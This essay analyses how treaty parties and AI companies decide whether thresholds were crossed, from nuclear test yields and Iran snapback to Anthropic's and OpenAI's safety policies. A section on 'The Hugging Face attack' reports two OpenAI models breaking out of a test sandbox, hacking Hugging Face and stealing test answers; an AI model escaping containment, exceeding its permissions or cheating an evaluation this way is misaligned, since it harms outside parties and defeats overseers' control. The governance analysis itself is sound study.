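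Self-judgment produced a correct finding in under five months, but the governments were partly lucky that the rumors were true. False rumors and a refusal made out of pride would have raised the limit just as easily. The clause also released the parties from a restriction that some may have been glad to lose, and an exception for a rival's progress would do the same for an AI company.

If a drafter must allow such an exception, the treaty's procedure is worth copying. The governments had to give reasons and wait, and they replaced the old limit with a higher one instead of abandoning limits. Treating silence as evidence also makes sense when only the suspected party knows the facts, although a company with nothing to hide may still refuse to show a competitor its plans.

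### Nuclear tests: a limit that nobody could measure directly

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT) from the end of March 1976. A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the air, in space and underwater but allowed underground tests of any size, as a participant in the 1970s talks recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007).

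Neither country could measure the other's explosions directly. Each estimated their size, or yield, from earthquake-like waves that it recorded far away. The usual formula is

m_b = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and m_b is the magnitude of the P waves, the fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The constants a and b depend on the test site. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, a widely used later version has a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. A test of exactly 150 kilotons there would have a magnitude of

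4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.08

Seismologists need explosions of known yield to work out the constants. American scientists had plenty of these for Nevada, but Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that differences in the Earth's crust and upper mantle make the same explosion look larger at the Soviet sites. Later estimates put the difference at about 0.35 magnitude units for tests near the limit. An analyst had to correct for it, and the estimated yield depended heavily on the correction. For a test of magnitude 6.08, and keeping b at 0.75, the results are:

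| Correction for Soviet geology | Value of a | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 440 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 4.30 | 240 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 4.45 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 4.50 | 130 kilotons |

Without the correction, an analyst would conclude that a Soviet bomb exactly at the permitted limit was nearly three times the permitted size. Changing the correction by 0.1 changes the estimate by about 36%.

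In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. It repeated the charge in later years. But seismologists who calculated the yields of the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 found them nearly identical and close to the 150-kiloton limit, as one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing right up to it. In 1986 the CIA reportedly adopted a new method that lowered its estimates by about a fifth, but the administration did not withdraw the charge.

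In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, studied whether anyone could verify the limit and whether the Soviet Union had kept to it. It found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance. But neither the agency nor anyone else had authority over either government. The Soviet Union also had the best evidence, since it knew the yields of its own tests.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem. A protocol to the 1974 treaty required each country to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the yields of two tests from each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the countries would exchange this data only after the treaty came into force, and the US Senate held off approving the treaty for 16 years, in part because critics doubted that anyone could verify it. The data that would have helped to answer them therefore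 stayed secret.

The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The allowance made sense for bombs that turned out a little stronger than planned, but it was too small to cover an error of 50% or more in the other side's measurements.

The deadlock eased in August and September 1988, when each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. The Americans preferred a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed without correcting for the Earth's mantle. Seismologists could then compare the result with distant recordings of the same explosion.

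The experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A new protocol allowed on-site and seismic measurements of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union had held its last test that October, so American teams never measured a Soviet test under the protocol. In the early 1990s Russia announced the yields of some past tests, and *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a formula for the site fits them remarkably well.

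A cap of 150 kilotons is about as precise as a threshold can be, yet the governments argued for years over the correction needed to apply it. If an AI treaty sets a numerical limit, the parties should agree on how to measure compliance and exchange the necessary data before the limit takes effect.

### Iran: one complaint and a deadline

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to restrict its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and ended the UN's sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal. But a new resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked it.

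The resolution got around this with a procedure called snapback, which reversed the default. Instead of voting on whether to punish Iran, the Council would vote on whether to keep the relief. The steps were as follows:

1. A participant in the deal that thinks another is failing to carry it out can refer the matter to a joint commission. The dispute procedure lasts up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025).
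2. If that does not resolve the matter, the participant can notify the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It does not have to convince anyone else.
3. If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president has to propose one. The Jewish Virtual Library reproduces the draft that resulted from this step in 2025.
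4. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification. Any permanent member can veto the continued relief, including the one that complained.
5. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions come back into force without a further vote.

The first attempt to use the procedure failed over who was allowed to complain. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to start snapback in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to do so whether or not it still took part in the deal. Most of the Council disagreed, and its president took no action.

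Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they had stayed in the deal. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The three governments warned the Council on August 12 that they could trigger snapback, and on August 28 notified it that they considered Iran to be in significant non-performance (United Nations, 2025). On September 19 only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes.

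The sanctions returned on September 27, according to a United Nations briefing, or on September 28, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. The dates differ because the deadline fell at midnight Greenwich time, when it was still the evening of September 27 in New York.

Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had skipped the required dispute procedure and had failed to keep their own side of the deal. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) also said that the process had to start with a referral under that procedure. The Europeans answered that they had activated the procedure in January 2020. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on the 18th, as originally scheduled, and that the restored sanctions had no legal force.

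So the reversed default worked as its drafters intended, since neither Russia nor China could veto the return of sanctions. But it could not make them enforce sanctions they considered void. The parties also argued less about Iran's uranium than about whether the complainants had followed the steps. A drafter who copies this arrangement should name the parties that can complain, specify whether a party that leaves keeps that right, and have a neutral official certify each step as it happens. Certifying the steps would be much easier than ruling on the underlying dispute.

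A power to complain can also go unused for years. The three governments waited more than five and a half years after starting the dispute procedure, and acted only 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. Complaining meant restoring all the old sanctions at once and probably ending what was left of the deal, so they had reason to keep negotiating. They finally had to choose as the expiry approached, because a notification after September 18 would have left less than 30 days before the resolution expired. An AI agreement could make parties more willing to complain by attaching a smaller consequence to complaints, such as a 30-day halt to one training run.

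### A treaty that relies on safety institutes

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and recommended their own, which would regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set that amount and approve how often each model is tested during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments in the treaty would have to ensure that the developer paused.

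The institutes would work from better evidence than the navies had in 1938. They could examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and require a safety case from the developer. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such tests fully reliable and comprehensive, and note that Britain's institute has warned against using tests to certify that a system is safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help.

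The proposal is unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the next, governments have to act if the institutes "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the institutes are neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous, the developer could cite the second sentence and continue its work.

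The institutes could also disagree with each other. Each belongs to a government that may want its own companies to succeed. If the American institute cleared an American model and the British one did not, no voting rule in the recommendations would settle the matter. Giving the decision to the developer's home institute would come close to letting each country judge for itself. A drafter could fix both problems by requiring the developer to pause until a stated number of institutes, including at least one from another country, confirm in writing that they are convinced.

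### A treaty that relies on the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has written a much more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body would run the system day to day, under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

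Under the draft treaty, a developer that breaks the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so no one has to prove what it intended. This replaces a forecast about where the research might lead with a question about how much computing the developer did.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent and argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording. The cap's history suggests that such limits prevent only some disputes. Their draft would work well for declared training runs, because developers would hand over their code and data and inspectors could count the operations, much like the on-site measurements under the 1990 protocol. For secret data centers, governments would have to infer the number of operations from clues such as electricity use, and they could easily disagree.

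Suppose intelligence agencies find a hidden site where 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips have been running for 40 days. The draft rates each chip at 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed the site could have done about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs use only part of that capacity. At 50% of full speed, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁴, well above the ban's limit, but at 25% it would be 0.85 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The owner could also claim that the chips were serving customers and not training anything. The site would still violate the draft, which also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and it is much easier to prove that undeclared chips exist than to prove what they computed.

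The draft also includes a plan for reaching the treaty in stages, with the United States and China testing their verification methods before the limits apply. They would then run their equivalent of the 1988 experiments at the start rather than 14 years later.

The harder problem is what happens when the two countries disagree. The draft's default varies from one decision to another:

| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
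|---|---|---|
| Allowing a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Keeping an emergency tightening of the limits beyond 30 days | The council | The tightening lapses |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | The council | No inspection |
| Finding that a country broke the treaty | The council | No finding |
| Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify | The technical body | Either country can apparently veto it |
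| Sabotaging or attacking a suspected project | Any country in the treaty, on "credible evidence" | The country can act, and the council reviews it afterwards |

Disagreement leads to caution for declared training runs, but it has the opposite effect under the emergency rule. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Under snapback, by contrast, 30 days without agreement brought the restrictions back.

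The rule on inspections has a similar weakness. If China suspected a secret American data center, the United States could block the inspection by voting against it in the council. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. There, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. (No country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so an easy procedure does not guarantee that anyone will use it.)

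If the council is deadlocked, a country that still believes its evidence could take what the draft calls protective actions, including cyberattacks and military strikes. The draft describes these as a last resort and requires them to be proportionate, with a public explanation from the attacker of what it is targeting and when it will stop. But the attacker judges the evidence itself, as the naval powers did in 1938. A mistake then would have meant some unnecessarily large battleships, while one under this draft could start a war between nuclear powers. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after presenting intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist.

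The argument for the vetoes is that neither country would sign without them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the council reflects the balance of power. The United States and China would also receive all the technical body's information and run their own investigations, so neither would depend on the other's vote to learn what was happening. But knowing about a violation is of limited use if a country can then only do nothing, attack or leave the treaty with a year's notice.

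The countries could choose an option between those extremes by borrowing two defaults from older agreements. An inspection could go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, with the accused country excluded from the vote. The drafters would have to add members to the two-member council for that vote to mean much. An emergency tightening could stay in force until both countries agreed to lift it. Either change would let a suspicious government delay its rival's projects with weak or invented complaints. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, and it could limit emergency tightenings in the same way. The United States and China might still refuse to give up their vetoes, but accepting inspectors after a 24-hour wait would be a smaller concession than accepting the other side's right to bomb a data center.

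## What happened when AI companies judged their own thresholds

Unlike a government invoking a treaty clause, an AI company applying its own safety policy has no other parties to answer to. The company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it, and it can rewrite the policy if the answer is inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI have both judged whether their models crossed thresholds, and outsiders disputed several of those judgments in 2026.

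### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

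The promise lasted almost two and a half years, but Anthropic kept changing the details. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In Kaplow's terms, it replaced a rule with a standard. It also put the burden of proof on itself, so the change did not simply weaken the policy.

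Another change that month is harder to defend. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would only prompt more evaluation and faster preparation. This was the Federal Reserve's "thresholds, not triggers" approach, applied to a threshold that was supposed to create an obligation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold as a stopgap and no longer believed that those abilities called for the stronger safeguards.

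Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some autonomy tests without updating the policy, and left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. These lapses were small, and the company disclosed them itself. One lesson it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

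In 2025 Anthropic changed its safety policy twice shortly before the stronger safeguards first applied. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and skill. About a week later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that risk. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because the company couldn't meet it in time.

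### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which replaced that policy on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the more demanding safeguards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these unilaterally.

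The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

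In the threshold formula, this amounts to claiming that e, the share of the loss that acting would avert, is small or even negative. The argument may be right, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's other reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Two weeks before the new policy, it had admitted that it was struggling to show, without subjective assessments, that a model had not crossed its research threshold. The company could not specify in advance which tests would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would be enough, so Version 3 calls for "a strong case for safety" instead of fixed lists of controls.

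Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had stated that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was giving up its freedom to change course later.

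Karnofsky is right about the text of the 2025 policy, and the critics are right about how Anthropic presented it. The policy's first sentence contains no exception for competitors, and few readers would expect the revision language to cancel the promise made there. The revision language worked as an unconditional exception, because Anthropic could drop the promise without showing that any particular rival was behaving recklessly. Anthropic could have written a narrower exception, as the naval powers did in 1936, and kept the pause in all other circumstances.

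### The current test for automated research

The most important threshold in the current policy concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic worries that such AI could improve so quickly that all the other dangers would arrive in rapid succession. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

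The test for dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power.

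The July 2026 wording of the research threshold was Anthropic's fifth in 21 months. The company added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it for version 3.0 and clarified it in April 2026. The April text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing to research. In July the company added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. It also changed the last condition to require that the trend seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, not just that it "could lead" there.

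Both July changes make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its earlier best rate without AI's help, but runs at 1.2 times that best rate with it. Progress is then 2.4 times what it would have been, which meets the April wording's requirement of a doubling. It does not meet the July wording, which also requires progress to be double the earlier best rate.

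Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at a steady rate. An auditor could also check the earlier best rate, whereas nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. But a company in the situation above would already depend on AI for more than half its progress, and the policy would not count this as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

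### Who decides, and the promise to delay

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. The two then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. A decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is already creating similar risks.

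Employees provide a partial check. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them must receive the full risk report. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to receive it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the research threshold, and if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

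Anthropic promises to slow down if no rival is close, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop if a careful rival was ahead. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's default is weak, because the promise lapses whenever the evidence about competitors is unclear, which the company expects to happen often. A drafter could reverse this default by requiring a delay unless Anthropic had clear evidence that a rival was close behind.

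Anthropic separately promises that if every competitor near its level has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can. If even one close competitor lacks such measures, neither promise to delay applies, although Anthropic may still choose to pause. This second case is probably the most likely, and it is where the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

### Staff surveys as evidence

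Anthropic judges each new model in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the research threshold was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom believed that better tools could make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

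A survey of 16 people is weak evidence even if they all answer candidly. If they were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of staff believing the opposite. The respondents also work for the company whose obligations depend on the answer, and many AI company employees own shares in their employer. However, they had used the model for real research, which few outsiders had done.

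The next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, was less reassuring. Of 18 participants, 1 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and 4 thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as had happened with the previous model. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but a company that follows up only with the people who gave alarming answers will tend to lower the count, whether or not those answers were right. It should have the same conversation with every participant and publish the answers from before and after.

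Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under version 3, which puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that section of the model's system card.

### The threshold is met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. That is a criticism of the reasoning, and does not mean that the risk was high. Anthropic's findings then changed quickly over the rest of the year:

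| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's finding | Basis or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 does not cross the earlier research threshold | Mainly a staff survey, and increasingly hard to rule out |
| August | The current threshold is not met | "Less confident" than before; acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 is "well below" Anthropic's human researchers | Effect on research speed in line with current trends |
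| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold | Uncertain |
| November 10 | The threshold is met | Expected progress, not current models |

The August quotation comes from SiliconANGLE, and the September finding from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The August finding was a close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the report's confidential version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of the required 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart. Most of the relevant researchers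 at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader assessment in November that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A company could cite the lower end of that range to deny that it had reached a threshold of 2 times, and a critic could cite the upper end to argue that the company had passed that threshold long ago.

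Anthropic announced the finding in a draft prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared successive drafts. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic told investors before it told readers of its safety policy.

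The finding did not contradict the previous day's system card, because the card covered only one model. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) was much more critical of the card's judgment and used the word "gaslit" in the heading of his discussion.

This may be the clearest case so far of a forecast trigger taking effect at an AI company, and the words "or expect" made it possible. Test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will be late. Even with those words, the finding came almost four months after the date on which METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed. At the rate METR reported, AI's time horizon would slightly more than double in that time.

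Anthropic acted on a forecast that outsiders could not check. It did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen evidence that it could not publish, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

The policy's plan for meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI searches for problems, systematic checks of the behavior of Anthropic's models, and public reports on progress. It does not require Anthropic to stop. On November 30 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the next model, but the plan contains no such delay. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead probably did not apply either, because OpenAI was reporting breakthroughs of its own and Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else was close.

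Under the policy in force until February, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop training. The old threshold for dramatic acceleration was worded differently, so the company might have argued that it had not reached it, and would certainly have had a stronger reason to. Anthropic may have found it easier to admit that it had met the threshold once doing so no longer threatened its business. A company about to sell shares might even benefit from telling investors that its AI is speeding up its research.

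### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards for a model rated High, and must halt development if a model is rated Critical. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

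OpenAI thus chose the more cautious rating when it was unsure about the threshold, and the dispute was over what that rating required. The safeguards for High models include protection against misalignment when the company uses a model heavily for its own work. This protection is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that a High rating for cybersecurity required this protection and that OpenAI had not provided it.

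OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

The disagreement looks like this:

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
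|---|---|---|
| Condition | High cyber risk | High cyber risk and long-range autonomy |
| Was it met? | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | No, because the model had not demonstrated autonomy |
| Did OpenAI have to add the protection? | Yes | No |

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that needs a person to restart it every few minutes has fewer chances to do harm without that person noticing. But the reading adds a second finding that OpenAI also makes itself, and OpenAI treated a lack of evidence differently in each. It gave the model a High rating although the evidence was not definitive, yet treated autonomy as absent because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about the rating, it would have had to show that the model lacked autonomy.

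When a term in a standard contract is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. If an AI company adopted the same principle for its safety policy, it would have to follow the stricter of two reasonable readings until it amended the text. People could still disagree about whether a reading is reasonable, but the company would have a reason to write clearly.

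### The Hugging Face attack

Two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment, as the company revealed in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

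OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 only High, but several experts told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. A model meets that definition if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

The founder of the Midas Project thought the attack was Critical on a plain reading, because the models had worked on their own over a weekend, trying different approaches and combining several unknown flaws. But he saw that OpenAI could argue that these flaws didn't count as "all severity levels", which might require something more serious, such as control of a computer's operating system.

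That defense answers only the first part of the definition, because the second part does not mention severity. To rely on the second part, critics would have to show that the attack was new and that Hugging Face was well defended, and neither term has an obvious meaning. Combining known types of flaws in a new order might count as a new attack or as ordinary hacking. The models do seem to have gone well beyond their instructions, since OpenAI had tried to confine them to the test environment.

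OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model was Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said that the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review with outside advisers, and that the company would publish a technical report. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, but it did not say whether development would stop during the review.

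Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. An explanation would have been useful even if the attack fell below the threshold, because it would have shown everyone what a model would have to do to count as Critical.

The attack also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the new models had reportedly operated by themselves for days. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now. The new models' behavior does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was less advanced, but the company could no longer use the same argument for its newer models.

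Even if OpenAI had admitted that a model was Critical, it might not have stopped for long. Its framework calls for a halt until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet the Critical level. Taken literally, this wording would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down the standards, before it had put the safeguards in place. A better condition for ending the halt would require the safeguards to be working and name someone outside the project to confirm that they are.

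### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. To avoid finding out too late that a model has reached one, the company sets a lower alert threshold on its tests, which a model should reach some time earlier. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level but that its successors might reach it within months, so the company planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

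Like the asteroid network's two thresholds, this has the advantage that nobody has much reason to dispute the lower threshold. Anthropic's current policy also says that earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research "may be sensible", but does not set any.

Google DeepMind sets both thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, so the alert does not solve the problem of who decides. Even after reaching the lower threshold, the company may not admit reaching the higher one. According to Semafor, its chief executive has also expressed doubts similar to Anthropic's, suggesting that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

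### Four kinds of failure

The disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI involve four different failures, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Five wordings of the research threshold in 21 months | "In conjunction with" and "of all severity levels" |
| An interested party makes the finding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | OpenAI found that its own model lacked autonomy |
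| The finding comes too late | Almost four months after METR thought it plausible | Critics identified a possible Critical model only after it had attacked another company |
| The company amends the promise before it binds | The promise to pause, dropped in February 2026 | Not an issue in these two disputes |

Vague wording was the most visible problem, but clearer wording alone would not have achieved much. If OpenAI had defined "all severity levels" precisely, it would still have decided for itself whether its model's attack met the definition. If Anthropic's 2023 thresholds had been perfectly clear, it could still have dropped the pause. The collective action argument does not depend on ambiguity, and a clear threshold would have made it more obvious that keeping the promise would soon require a sacrifice.

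Fixing vague wording also gives a company a respectable reason to amend its promise. Anthropic's July 2026 revision resolved a real ambiguity in the research threshold, but the same paragraph also raised the threshold, one week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the timing deliberately, but neither a suspicious outsider nor an honest company could prove whether it did.

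Late findings are the easiest of the four for a company to reduce without outside cooperation. Its policy can count expected progress as well as observed progress, as Anthropic's does, and set a lower threshold that gives early warning, as Google DeepMind's does. It can also require a provisional halt during a review. But each of these measures makes the company act on weaker evidence, which gives whoever makes the finding more room to reach the answer they prefer.

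## Putting the finding in outside hands

If a company would lose money by admitting that its model has crossed a threshold, it makes sense for someone else to decide whether it has. The company could commission an outside reviewer, let evaluators work in its offices, agree to accept an expert panel's verdict, or leave the decision to a regulator or a court. So far, AI companies have mostly let outsiders comment on their findings, often months later, but not overrule them.

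### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and sometimes asks outsiders to review it. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it. They then comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and what Anthropic left out of the public version.

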